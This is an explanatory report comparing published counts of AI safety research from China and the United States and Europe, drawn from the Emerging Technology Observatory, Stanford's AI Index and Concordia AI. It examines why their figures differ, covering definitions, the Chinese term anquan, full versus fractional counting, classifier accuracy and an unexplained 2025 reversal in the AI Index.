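# How Much AI Safety Research China Publishes Compared with the West: The Published Counts and Why They Differ

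## What a count of AI safety papers measures

AI safety research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their makers intend without causing harm. Its subjects range from image classifiers that fail in bad weather to chatbots that help people plan crimes. Several organisations have tried to measure how much of this research comes from China and how much from the United States and other Western countries. They collect publications, pick out the ones on AI safety, and tally them by country, a method called a bibliometric count. Their figures for China differ.

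Three organisations have produced the main counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, publishes its counts for AI safety and other technical fields in an online dashboard called the *Research Almanac*. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly statistical report that began in 2017. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance, keeps a database of Chinese safety papers and uses it for reports such as *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Other researchers have made smaller counts of single research areas or institutions.

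All of these counts measure the volume of published research. Companies and militaries leave some of their work unpublished, so no count of papers can include it. ETO's *Documentation* for the dashboard warns users not to conclude from publication figures alone that one country is ahead of another.

A count of AI safety papers depends on five choices: which publications to search, what qualifies as AI safety, how to assign a paper to a country, which years to combine, and whether to report a total, a share or a growth rate. Each choice can change China's figure, sometimes by a lot.

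### Which publications to search

A count's corpus is the set of publications it covers. ETO's is the largest. According to its *Documentation*, ETO's Merged Academic Corpus holds more than 280 million scholarly articles, and the dashboard uses those with an English title or abstract. HAI covers only papers accepted by six leading AI conferences. Concordia AI includes published papers and preprints, which authors post online before peer review.

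The language limit matters most for China. Chinese is the second most common language of academic publishing, but Chinese policies have made it hard for ETO to get Chinese-language publication data. ETO therefore left out every article without an English title or abstract, and it asks readers to be especially careful with its figures for China. An article in Chinese with an English abstract can still be counted if it is in the corpus.

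A count of conference papers leaves out laboratories that publish only in journals or as preprints. Its yearly totals are easy to compare, though, because the same venues apply broadly similar standards every year. HAI acknowledges that its six conferences do not represent the whole field.

The set of papers that a count draws on can also change. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes an update in which ETO dropped Web of Science, a commercial database, and with it roughly 7% of the publications it had previously included. ETO checked that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so comparisons between countries should still hold, but raw totals from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

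### What qualifies as AI safety

ETO points out that the field has no authoritative journal, no category of its own in the main research repositories and no accepted standard for what belongs in it. Each organisation has therefore had to define AI safety research itself and find a way to apply its definition to thousands of papers. Concordia AI selects papers by hand. HAI searches for keywords and then has people or a language model check the results. ETO uses a classifier, a model trained to identify AI safety papers.

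All of these methods still depend on judgement. While building its classifier, ETO had a second group of researchers label 256 articles that its staff had already labelled using the same written definition. The two groups agreed 75% of the time. Because they disagreed this often even with a shared definition, small differences between countries in any such count deserve little weight.

The counts differ widely in which papers they include. The AI Index counts work on "responsible AI", which covers fairness, privacy, transparency, security and safety, so it includes a paper on training models without exposing private data. ETO's definition usually excludes such a paper. A paper on gender bias in a small image classifier fits both the AI Index's definition and ETO's, but Concordia AI would leave it out because its category, "frontier AI safety", covers only the most capable general models and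 dangerous specialised ones.

What counts as AI safety also depends on the language. English has two words, *safety* and *security*, where Chinese technical writing uses one, 安全 (*anquan*). The usual Chinese name for the field, 人工智能安全, therefore covers both AI safety and AI security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), uses safety for the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security for the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car that misjudges the road because its sensors are too weak has a safety problem, while a car that an attacker controls remotely has a security problem. Chinese engineers can call either one 安全风险, an *anquan* risk. Zhao proposes a separate word for security, 安保 (*anbao*), but accepts that laws and national standards will keep their present names for now.

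Concordia AI faced this overlap when writing about Chinese research in English. It left out the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data security and the physical security of laboratories. It kept some topics that belong to both fields, such as a model's resistance to deliberate attack and the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks. It translated the term as "AI safety/security" where the meaning in a Chinese text was ambiguous.

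A total for 人工智能安全 papers from a Chinese database or official can mislead anyone who cites it, because it probably covers a wider field than an English reader would expect, including a good deal of data protection and network defence. ETO and HAI work from English text, so the Chinese term does not directly affect their counts.

English writers don't always separate "safety" from "security", though. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) documents technical and policy writers using the terms interchangeably, and cites the International AI Safety Report, which treats malicious use as a safety matter. The keyword lists in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put "safety" and "security" in one group with "cybersecurity" and "fraud detection". That group is closer in scope to the Chinese term than to Concordia AI's category.

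### How to assign a paper to a country

ETO assigns papers to countries by author affiliation, the institution an author names on the paper, and not by nationality. In ETO's example, a professor moves from the University of Texas to the University of Tokyo. Her earlier papers still count as American, and her later ones count as Japanese. By the same rule, papers a Chinese citizen writes at Stanford count as American.

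A count also needs a rule for papers with authors in several countries. For example, a paper might have four authors, two at Chinese universities, one at an American university and one at a British university. Full counting credits one paper to each country with at least one author, so China, the United States and the United Kingdom get one each. Fractional counting splits the credit, usually equally among the authors, which would give China half a paper and the other two countries a quarter each.

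| Country | Full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 0.50 |
| United States | 1 | 0.25 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 3 | 1 |

Full counting counts a paper with authors in three countries three times, once for each country. Many specialists prefer fractional counting for comparing countries, because the national figures add up to the true total and the shares to 100%. Full counting is simpler, and it is a reasonable way to measure how many papers people in a country helped write.

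ETO states that it uses full counting. The AI Index's note on method gives no rule for countries, but its figures imply that Stanford HAI also credited joint papers to more than one place. The relevant chapter, *Responsible AI* (2026), reports 1,521 papers for 2025, while the figures for the ten leading countries and territories add up to 1,811. Fractional counting cannot produce a sum larger than the total. Papers that belong to more than one topic don't explain the excess either, because counting them once per topic raises the total only to 1,756.

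The way joint papers are counted affects even a simple comparison of two countries. Suppose that 100 papers have only Chinese authors, 200 have only American authors and 50 have both. Full counting credits each joint paper to both countries, giving China 150 papers and the United States 250, a China-to-US ratio of 0.60. Fractional counting divides the credit for each joint paper. If it splits evenly, the totals are 125 and 225, a ratio of 0.56. Without the joint papers, the ratio is 0.50. Full counting therefore brings the ratio closer to 1, and the effect grows with the number of joint papers.

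Some counts use stricter rules. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a count that credits each paper only to the organisation presumed to have led the work, so one Google DeepMind author among university researchers does not make it a DeepMind paper. Applied to countries, that rule would credit the invented paper entirely to whichever country led it. Concordia AI requires a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors.

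The sources also differ in what they count as Chinese research. HAI lists Hong Kong separately. ETO uses "country" for any place with its own international standard code, so territories may appear apart from the states they belong to. Concordia AI includes work from the University of Hong Kong in its survey of Chinese research. The sources also classify multinational companies differently. ETO's *AI safety* page lists Microsoft as an American company, while Concordia AI counts Microsoft's Asian research laboratory among the key Chinese groups. Concordia AI also counts a safety team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, although researchers based in the United States did the relevant work.

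### What "Western" means

In most of these comparisons, "Western" means the United States alone, though some give a separate figure for Europe. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a summary of an earlier edition of the data, gives separate shares for papers with American, Chinese and European authors. HAI ranks individual countries and territories and mentions Europe's output in passing. Concordia AI counts only Chinese papers, so its database has no Western figure for comparison.

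Under full counting, the American and European shares can't be added to get a Western share, because a paper by American and European researchers counts fully toward both. For the invented paper, the American and British shares are each 100%, so adding them would give a Western share of 200%.

The error is harder to spot in a larger set. Imagine 100 papers, of which 40 have an American author, 30 have a European author and 15 have both. Those 15 sit in both groups, so the number of papers with at least one Western author is

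40 + 30 − 15 = 55,

and the Western share is 55%. Simple addition gives 70%. The correction needs the number of joint papers, and ETO's summary does not supply it. Without that number a reader can only set limits. The combined share cannot be smaller than the larger of the two shares (40% here, if every European paper also had an American author) or larger than their sum (70%, if none did). Adding up individual European countries makes matters worse, since a paper with German, French and Italian authors then counts three times.

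A China-to-US ratio presented as a comparison with the West overstates China's relative output, because it leaves out every European, Canadian or Australian paper without an American author.

### Which years to pool, and which figure to report

Most counts combine several years because a single year's figure can be erratic. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, its next summary covers 2018 to 2023, and its current page covers 2019 to 2024. HAI publishes single-year figures and a cumulative total for 2019 to 2025.

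Adding up papers over several years favours the country that started early. Suppose country A publishes 500 papers in each of six years, while country B publishes 100, 200, 300, 400, 600 and then 900. A leads by 3,000 to 2,500 over the whole period, but B leads by 900 to 500 in the last year, so a writer could accurately report either country as ahead. The most recent figures also tend to be too low in a corpus like ETO's, because new publications and their details take time to arrive.

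The same data can make two countries look similar by total and very different by growth rate. ETO's current page lists 2,588 articles for Germany and 2,327 for India, shares of 5% and 4%, but output grew 139% over the period in Germany and 1,481% in India. A country that starts from very few papers can grow very quickly and still publish less than another, so a growth rate means little without the paper counts.

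A country's share also depends on which papers the total includes. Some articles in ETO's corpus have no information about where their authors work. ETO counts them in the worldwide total but cannot credit them to any country, which lowers every country's share. If a corpus held 1,000 papers, with 160 known to be Chinese and 200 of unknown origin, China's share would be 16% of all papers but 20% of the 800 with a known origin. The China-to-US ratio avoids this problem as long as Chinese and American papers lack this information about equally often.

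## The Emerging Technology Observatory's count of English-language articles

ETO's count is the broadest of the three. Its current release covers 2019 to 2024 and counts 6,772 AI safety articles for China and 11,829 for the United States, a China-to-US ratio of 0.57. ETO staff labelled fewer than 3,000 articles by hand, and software trained on those labels classified the rest. The figures therefore depend on how the staff defined AI safety and how accurately the software applied that definition.

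### Building the corpus and finding the AI articles

ETO updates its Merged Academic Corpus weekly from five sources: The Lens, a commercial database; OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two large open catalogues of research; the preprint server arXiv; and Papers with Code, a site for machine learning papers. The same article often appears in several of them, so ETO's software merges duplicates. It treats two records as the same article if they share at least two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). One of the four is enough if the records also have the same year or the same authors' surnames. The software also matches records from the same year with nearly identical text. ETO assigns the merged article the earliest year on record, so a preprint from December 2022 that appears at a conference in 2023 counts once, under 2022.

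In 2022, the corpus included China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese database of academic work, according to *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)* by CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO. ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to journals available only in China, so the safety count misses articles in those journals even if they have English abstracts.

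ETO next identified the articles on AI. It trained a text model to recognise AI research from a title and abstract, using the subject tags that authors and editors assign to each paper on arXiv. It then ran the model on every other article in the corpus from 2010 onward that had an English title or abstract. An article enters the safety count only if it is classified as AI research and also passes a separate test for safety.

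### What the definition covers

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world conditions with minimal harmful side effects. The definition includes real-world conditions because good laboratory results may not carry over to everyday use, where a system encounters unfamiliar data and sometimes deliberate attacks. An article counts only if safety is its main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of a paper about something else isn't enough.

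The staff who labelled articles also had a list of topics that usually fall inside or outside the definition. Many of the exclusions are close neighbours of something that ETO includes:

| Usually included | Usually excluded |
|---|---|
| Robustness to attacks, noise and unfamiliar data | General improvements in accuracy or efficiency |
| Ways to make a system follow a particular idea of fairness or ethics | Arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean |
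| Unwanted bias in a system or its training data | Most work on privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Testing, monitoring and control of AI systems | Use of AI against other dangers, such as crime or network intrusion |
| Governance measures that affect how a system performs | Most public policy research |
| Explainability, and alignment with human values and intentions | Research agendas, polls of researchers and counts of papers |

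Explainability is the study of why a system produced a given output. Alignment research is work on making a system pursue the goals people actually have. The definition also covers reward specification, which deals with goals that designers stated badly or left out.

ETO calls policy research "less likely" to qualify because it usually concerns the incentives of companies and governments more than the AI systems themselves. Side effects must also be direct, so an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some governments would not count, although many people would call that a safety concern. ETO's rule was to leave out any article whose subject was unclear.

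Even with these exclusions, ETO calls the definition "broad by design". An article on image classifiers that fail in fog counts as much as one on whether an advanced chatbot deceives its users, so readers can't tell from ETO's totals how much of the second kind of work either country produces.

### From hand-labelled articles to a classifier

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as AI safety or not. They had gathered candidates from AI research in general and from conferences, workshops and online collections concerned with safety. ETO then used a technique called weak supervision, which supplements a small number of careful human labels with a large number of rough automatic ones. It worked as follows:

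1. ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 and split them all into a development set (15%), a validation set (15%) and a training set (70%).
2. Using the development set, it developed 83 labelling functions, which are simple rules that vote on whether an article is about safety. Of these, 69 look for keywords, text patterns or ranges of dates, and 14 use groups of articles with similar wording. A rule of the first type might vote yes whenever an abstract contains "adversarial example".
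3. It selected rules with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74% of a rule's votes agreed with the staff's labels.
4. It combined the votes into a single "weak" label for each training article.
5. It trained a classifier on the weak labels and tested it on the validation set.
6. It ran the finished classifier on all the English-language AI articles in the corpus.

An article in the development set received votes from about five rules on average, and the votes conflicted on about a tenth of the articles. When the votes are combined, the other rules can outvote one rule's mistake.

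Some of the rules used the year of publication. If recent articles got a yes vote partly for being recent, the classifier could overstate how fast the field has grown. ETO doesn't report how much these rules influenced the result. They would matter less when comparing China and the United States within a single year, since the same rules apply to both.

### How accurate the classifier is

ETO reports that the classifier found 79.8% of the articles in the validation set that staff had marked as AI safety (its recall). Of the articles it flagged, staff had also marked 73.1% as AI safety (its precision).

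Suppose 1,000 articles really are about safety. With those scores, the classifier finds 798 of them and misses 202. It also flags 294 articles on other subjects, for a total of 1,092. That total is only 9% too high because the wrong inclusions roughly offset the omissions, but more than a quarter of the articles counted aren't about safety.

The scores are also estimates. If ETO split the hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, the validation set held only about 420 of them, so each score has a margin of error of several percentage points.

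The validation set was also unlike the corpus. Together with ETO's combined score for safety and non-safety articles (a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%), the figures imply that roughly 30% of the hand-labelled validation articles were about safety. The classifier flags only about 3% of the AI articles that ETO counts for 2019 to 2024. High precision is harder to achieve when the target is rare. Imagine a classifier that finds 80% of safety articles and wrongly accepts 1% of all others:

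- If 300 of 1,000 articles are about safety, it flags 240 correctly and 7 wrongly, a precision of 97%.
- If only 30 of 1,000 are about safety, it flags 24 correctly and about 10 wrongly, a precision of 71%.

However, staff chose articles that might be about safety, so the validation set probably contained more near misses than the corpus does, and near misses are the hardest articles to sort. ETO gives no precision figure for the whole corpus, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

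The errors distort the comparison between countries if they affect one country's count more than another's. If, hypothetically, 20% of the Chinese articles and 30% of the American ones were false positives, removing them would raise the China-to-US ratio from 0.57 to 0.65. With the percentages reversed, the ratio would fall to 0.50. ETO reports accuracy only for all countries together, so its figures can't rule out a difference of this size.

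### The three releases

ETO has published three sets of figures, each covering six years. It released the first in April 2024, the second in 2025, and the third in 2026 with *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. ETO last updated the site on 11 August 2026, and the AI safety page still covered 2019 to 2024 that November.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles worldwide | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,300 |
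| US share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| China's share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Europe's share | 19% | 18% | not given |
| US share of top-cited papers | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| China's share of top-cited papers | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Europe's share of top-cited papers | 15% | 17% | not given |
| China-to-US ratio, all articles | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| China-to-US ratio, top-cited papers | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The ratios for the first two releases come from rounded shares, so they could be off by about 0.02. The worldwide total for 2019 to 2024 is also calculated. Dividing the 11,829 American articles by their 21% share gives a total of about 56,300. Because ETO rounds its percentages, the total could be anywhere from about 55,000 to 57,500.

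The rows of this table cover overlapping periods, and ETO changed its sources and affiliation data between releases, so the rows are not a time series. The fall in the American share from 40% to 21% is partly due to these changes in the data.

Growth within each release is a little easier to interpret. ETO found that worldwide output grew 315% from 2017 to 2022. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gave the yearly totals as about 1,800 articles in 2017 and more than 7,000 in 2022. ETO found almost the same growth, 312%, from 2018 to 2023. In the current release, output grew 66% in the United States and 365% in China from 2019 to 2024. The 2024 figures may still rise a little as late records arrive.

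The American lead is unusual for AI research. ETO credits China with 25% of all AI articles from the same six years and the United States with 14%. In autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating machines, it credits China with 19% and the United States with 18%.

Both national totals include articles that Chinese and American researchers wrote together. ETO also publishes a dataset that counts joint articles for each pair of countries and includes AI safety as a topic, so a reader can subtract them from the totals. The dataset leaves out any year in which a pair had fewer than 25 joint articles. An article with authors in three countries appears under three pairs, so adding up the pairs would overstate the number of joint articles.

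### Highly cited articles

In ETO's data, an article from China is almost as likely to be top-cited as one from the United States. The current release lists 916 top-cited papers among China's 6,772 articles (13.5%) and 1,643 among the United States' 11,829 (13.9%). In each release, the China-to-US ratio is about the same for top-cited papers as for all articles. The data therefore do not support the argument, which writers sometimes base on top-cited papers, that China publishes a lot of safety research but little that matters. The top-cited share differs more between some other countries, such as India, at only 4%, and Australia, at 19%.

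The United States has a clearer lead in average citations, with 48.1 per article to China's 35.5. Part of this gap is probably because Chinese output grew much faster, so more of China's articles are recent and have had less time to be cited. The top-cited measure largely avoids this problem by comparing articles from the same year.

Most of the gap in average citations also comes from a small number of articles. The United States has produced more of the field's top-cited papers, and those papers average 235.3 citations, compared with 171.8 for China's. The averages for the remaining articles are fairly close, at about 18 for American articles and 14 for Chinese ones, as implied by ETO's figures.

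AI safety articles are cited more, on average, than AI articles overall. ETO found an average of 33 citations per safety article in its first release and 28 in its second, compared with 16 for all AI articles in both releases.

### Institutions and companies

The current release ranks organisations separately for all AI safety articles and for top-cited papers. The table combines ETO's two top tens, and a dash means the organisation is outside that top ten.

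| Organisation | Country | All articles | Top-cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | 646 | 126 |
| Tsinghua University | China | 588 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 494 | 83 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | United States | 452 | 86 |
| Stanford University | United States | 445 | 93 |
| University of California, Berkeley | United States | 412 | 87 |
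| Google | United States | 363 | 119 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | United States | 358 | – |
| Technical University of Munich | Germany | 340 | – |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 86 |
| Nanyang Technological University | Singapore | – | 75 |
| University of Washington | United States | – | 73 |

Tsinghua has more top-cited papers than any other organisation. About a quarter of its safety articles are top-cited, compared with about a third of Google's and a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's. Carnegie Mellon's top-cited papers have more citations on average than Tsinghua's (365.7 to 162.9), which fits the national pattern.

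Only two Chinese organisations are in either list. But the research is spread across many organisations, and even Carnegie Mellon accounts for barely 1% of the articles worldwide. American organisations were more dominant in the earlier releases. For 2018 to 2023, ETO ranked Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford highest and Tsinghua fifth, and the rest of the top ten were American.

China trails the United States by more among leading companies than across all articles. Six of ETO's ten leading companies are American: Google (363 articles), Microsoft (326), IBM (241), Amazon (194), Meta (124) and Nvidia (83). Three are Chinese: Tencent (162), Alibaba (125) and Baidu (76), which together match Google's total. The other is the German engineering company Bosch (93). The Chinese companies' combined total is 0.27 times that of the US companies, about half the China-to-US ratio for all articles.

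OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not in the top ten. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that OpenAI was not a major contributor in the first release either. These companies are much younger than IBM or Microsoft, and ETO's corpus covers journals, preprint servers and similar outlets, so it can miss research that a company publishes only on its own website.

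The rankings also depend on how each organisation's name appears in the records, so small differences in rank mean little. ETO does not combine the parts of a larger organisation, so articles by "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" may count separately. In its list for all AI research, ETO ranks the Chinese Academy of Sciences separately from the university it runs.

### Articles without a country

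ETO assigns each article to a country based on the affiliations its authors gave. It uses software to try to match each affiliation to a known organisation, then looks up the organisation's country in a public registry. If the registry has no entry, ETO tries to identify the country with a model. ETO acknowledges that this process leaves some publications without a country and may give others the wrong one.

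The current figures suggest that this affects many AI safety articles. The counts for the ten countries that ETO lists add up to 31,796, out of about 56,300 articles worldwide. At least 24,500 articles, or 44%, therefore have no recorded author from any of the ten. The real number is higher because the total of 31,796 counts some joint articles more than once.

Many of these 24,500 articles must have no country assigned to them, because countries outside the top ten can't plausibly account for them all. Japan, in tenth place, has 931 articles, so it would take at least 27 lower-ranked countries, each publishing about as much as Japan, to reach 24,500.

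ETO does not publish that number for AI safety, and the two related figures in its documentation cannot replace it. ETO reports that 21% of all articles in the corpus have no author data, but that figure covers every subject and period. It also reports that 28% of organisations have no country data, but that figure gives an organisation with a single article the same weight as Tsinghua.

Comparing groups of articles gives some idea of the problem. The ten leading countries' totals add up to 56% of all AI safety articles, compared with about 70% for AI research as a whole and about 73% for top-cited safety papers. Well-cited articles probably have better records, which would help explain why the Chinese and American shares are both higher among top-cited papers than among all articles.

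The effect on shares and ratios is easiest to see with an invented number. Suppose that 12,000 of the 56,300 articles have no country.

| Treatment of the 12,000 articles | US articles | Chinese articles | US share | China's share | China-to-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total, as ETO does | 11,829 | 6,772 | 21% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Remove them from the total | 11,829 | 6,772 | 27% | 15% | 0.57 |
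| Find that 4,000 are American and 1,000 Chinese | 15,829 | 7,772 | 28% | 14% | 0.49 |
| Find that 2,000 are American and 3,000 Chinese | 13,829 | 9,772 | 25% | 17% | 0.71 |

Removing the articles with no known country from the total raises both shares but leaves the ratio at 0.57. The ratio changes only in the last two rows, where those articles are more often American or more often Chinese than the articles with a known country.

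The count may be skewed against either country. ETO has translated only part of its data, so Chinese affiliations may be harder to match. However, American articles seem to have dropped out of the count. They made up 30% of the 45,000 articles in the second release, or about 13,500, but the current release has only 11,829. The period moved forward by just one year, and American output was growing, so the number should have risen. Changes in ETO's data must explain most of the fall.

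ETO describes the affiliation data behind the current release as more accurate, so earlier releases may have credited the United States with articles that had no American author. But the current release may fail to identify some articles as American. In *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, Jahn found OpenAlex records that listed authors' names but no affiliations, after users reported that coverage had declined following a new version in November 2025. OpenAlex is one of ETO's five sources, though it is unclear whether the problem affected the safety count. If the current release misses a larger share of American articles than of Chinese ones, the true China-to-US ratio is below 0.57.

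## The AI Index's count of responsible AI papers at major conferences

ETO's count puts the United States ahead of China, but the latest figures in Stanford HAI's AI Index put China ahead by about two to one. The Index credits China with 812 responsible AI papers at six conferences in 2025 and the United States with 394. For 2024, it credits the United States with 788 and China with 322. The American figure therefore fell by exactly half in one year, while the Chinese figure rose to about two and a half times its 2024 level. Both years' figures appear in the Index's 2026 edition, but it is uncertain whether research itself changed that much in a year.

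### How the count works

Stanford HAI collects papers from the websites or online archives of six conferences. Four cover AI or machine learning in general, and two specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI. The 2024 shares in the table below come from the previous edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

| Conference | Responsible AI papers as a share of all papers, 2024 | 2025 |
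|---|---|---|
| AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | 13.4% | 8.0% |
| Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) | 63.3% | 54.7% |

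The staff search these papers using a keyword list for each of four topics: fairness and bias, privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, and security. A paper can match more than one list. For example, "audits" is on the security list and "audit" is on the transparency list, so a paper about auditing AI systems may count under both topics.

None of the keyword lists includes "alignment", "robustness" or "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). A paper on making chatbots follow their users' intentions is counted only if it also contains a listed word, such as "safety". Some listed keywords, including "causality" and "fraud detection", can match papers that have nothing to do with harm from AI systems.

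A second step removes papers that match a keyword by accident. For the 2025 edition, people checked every match. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI had people check only the matches for the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias". For the rest, it gave each title and abstract to a large language model and relied on the model's label. Stanford HAI doesn't report how often the model was right.

Stanford HAI says even less about how it assigns papers to countries. It doesn't explain where it gets authors' affiliations or what it does when one is missing, though it appears to use full counting. Both editions list Hong Kong separately. Including it would put China's 2025 figure between 812 and 910, depending on how many of Hong Kong's 98 papers also have authors in mainland China, but would make little difference to the comparison with the United States.

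Both editions sometimes call the papers "submissions", but the figures are for accepted papers.

### The breakdown by topic

The count grew from 329 papers in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. Papers with several topics appear in several rows below.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 162 | 168 | 215 | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 57 | 98 | 150 | 169 | 212 | 408 | 462 |
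| Transparency and explainability | 89 | 134 | 189 | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 39 | 124 | 150 | 92 | 213 | 186 | 248 |
| All responsible AI papers | 329 | 489 | 644 | 696 | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

Security and safety is the largest topic and gained the most papers in 2025 (120). Stanford HAI also calls it the fastest-growing topic, but privacy grew faster in percentage terms, by 33% compared with 23% for security and safety.

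The counts for individual topics vary more from year to year than the total does. Security and safety papers almost doubled in 2024 after falling slightly in 2023, and privacy papers more than doubled in 2023 after a sharp fall. A one-year change is therefore weak evidence of a trend, even in the worldwide counts.

Stanford HAI doesn't break the topics down by country, so its count of 812 papers for China covers fairness, privacy and explainability as well as safety. Worldwide, 880 of the 1,521 papers in 2025 were not about security and safety. It is very unlikely that all 812 of China's papers are among those 880, but the published figures don't rule it out, so they can't support a claim that China leads the United States in safety research.

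### The figures by country

Each edition lists the ten leading countries and territories for its latest year. The 2026 edition also restates the 2024 figures for the United States and China. A dash means Stanford HAI gives no figure.

| | 2024, from the 2025 edition | 2024, from the 2026 edition | 2025, from the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
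| Germany | 80 | – | 68 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | – | 103 |
| Canada | 55 | – | 54 |
| Hong Kong | 46 | – | 98 |
| India | 42 | – | – |
| Singapore | 39 | – | 112 |
| Japan | 36 | – | – |
| Netherlands | 31 | – | – |
| Australia | – | – | 84 |
| South Korea | – | – | 57 |
| Italy | – | – | 29 |
| Europe | 298 | – | – |
| All papers | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |
| China-to-US ratio | 0.40 | 0.41 | 2.06 |

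In the 2025 edition, Europe was slightly ahead of China for 2024, with 298 papers to 268. The 2026 edition gives no number for Europe but reports that its output fell in both 2024 and 2025.

China's figure for 2025 is high even compared with the combined total for several Western countries. The counts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Germany, Canada and Italy add up to 732, with some joint papers counted more than once. The total leaves out the smaller European countries, so the West as a whole may still have published more than China.

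The United States remains ahead over 2019 to 2025 as a whole. For 2019 to 2024, Stanford HAI counted 3,158 responsible AI papers from the United States, 1,100 from China and 485 from the United Kingdom. Adding the 2025 papers gives about 3,550 for the United States and 1,910 for China, a China-to-US ratio of 0.54, compared with 2.06 for 2025 alone.

### Did the method change?

A fall from 788 papers to 394 is far too large to be chance, since random variation in counts of this size would normally be a few dozen papers. Either American researchers had half as many papers accepted, or the way Stanford HAI counted them changed.

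Both editions use the same six conferences and the same keywords. People checked the keyword matches for the earlier edition, and the later edition used both people and a language model. This change could have affected the number of papers in 2025, but it is hard to see how it would remove American papers and add Chinese ones, because the model judged only titles and abstracts. Stanford HAI seems not to have applied the new check to earlier years, since the worldwide figures for 2019 to 2024 are identical in both editions.

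The country counts for 2024 changed between the two editions, although the worldwide total stayed at 1,278. The American figure rose from 669 to 788 and the Chinese figure from 268 to 322. The set of papers was apparently the same, so Stanford HAI must have changed the countries it credited for some of them. The 2026 edition doesn't mention the revision.

This revision can't explain the reversal by itself, because it raised the American figure by 18% and the Chinese figure by 20%, which left the ratio almost unchanged. It may have made 2024 and 2025 easier to compare. In the 2025 edition, the ten leading places together had 1.04 credits per paper for 2024. If all ten figures rose as much as the American and Chinese ones did, that would become about 1.24, close to the 1.19 for 2025. Stanford HAI may therefore have processed both years in the same way, though it doesn't say so.

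The counts also show signs of an earlier break. Subtracting the 2024 figures from the cumulative totals in the 2025 edition gives each country's count for 2019 to 2023, out of 3,150 papers worldwide.

| Share of papers with an author from | 2019–2023 | 2024, from the 2025 edition | 2024, from the 2026 edition | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 79% | 52% | 62% | 26% |
| China | 26% | 21% | 25% | 53% |
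| United Kingdom | 13% | 5% | – | 7% |

In the 2025 edition, the 2024 shares of all three countries are below their averages for the previous five years, and the British share is less than half its average. A likely reason is that Stanford HAI identified fewer authors' countries for 2024 than for earlier years, and then filled in some of the gaps for the next edition. Less international collaboration could also lower all three shares, but hardly by this much. The 2025 edition describes the geographic distribution since 2019 as "relatively consistent", which these shares seem to contradict.

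### Could the 2025 figures be wrong?

The simplest mistake would be that the two countries' labels were swapped. If the United States had 812 papers in 2025 and China 394, American output would have grown 3% and Chinese output 22%, and the year would look ordinary.

A map in the 2026 edition is consistent with 394 US papers in 2025, but probably not with 812. It groups countries by their total papers from 2019 to 2025, and its top band ends at 3,900. With 812 papers in 2025, the US total would be at least 3,970, which is above that limit unless Stanford HAI also lowered its figures for earlier years. The accompanying text calls the reversal "sharp", so the editors had evidently noticed it. A mistake in the chart alone is therefore unlikely, but a mistake in the underlying data would have affected the chart, the text and the map.

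Missing affiliations could explain only part of the change. If Stanford HAI failed to identify the country of many American authors, the American figure would be too low, but that wouldn't add any Chinese papers. If China had kept its 2024 share, it would have had about 383 papers in 2025, less than half the published figure.

A single error could produce both changes if it moved papers from one country to the other. For example, guessing authors' countries from their names would count many Chinese-born researchers at American universities under China. Nothing in the AI Index suggests that Stanford HAI did this. A correction would also have to move 209 papers, about a quarter of China's total, to the United States just to make the two countries equal. A correction like the one to the 2024 figures would be too small, since raising the American figure by 18% would give only 465.

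The exact halving is probably a coincidence. If Stanford HAI had counted every American paper twice in 2024, the correct count would be 394, but the 2025 edition had already reported 669 American papers for that year.

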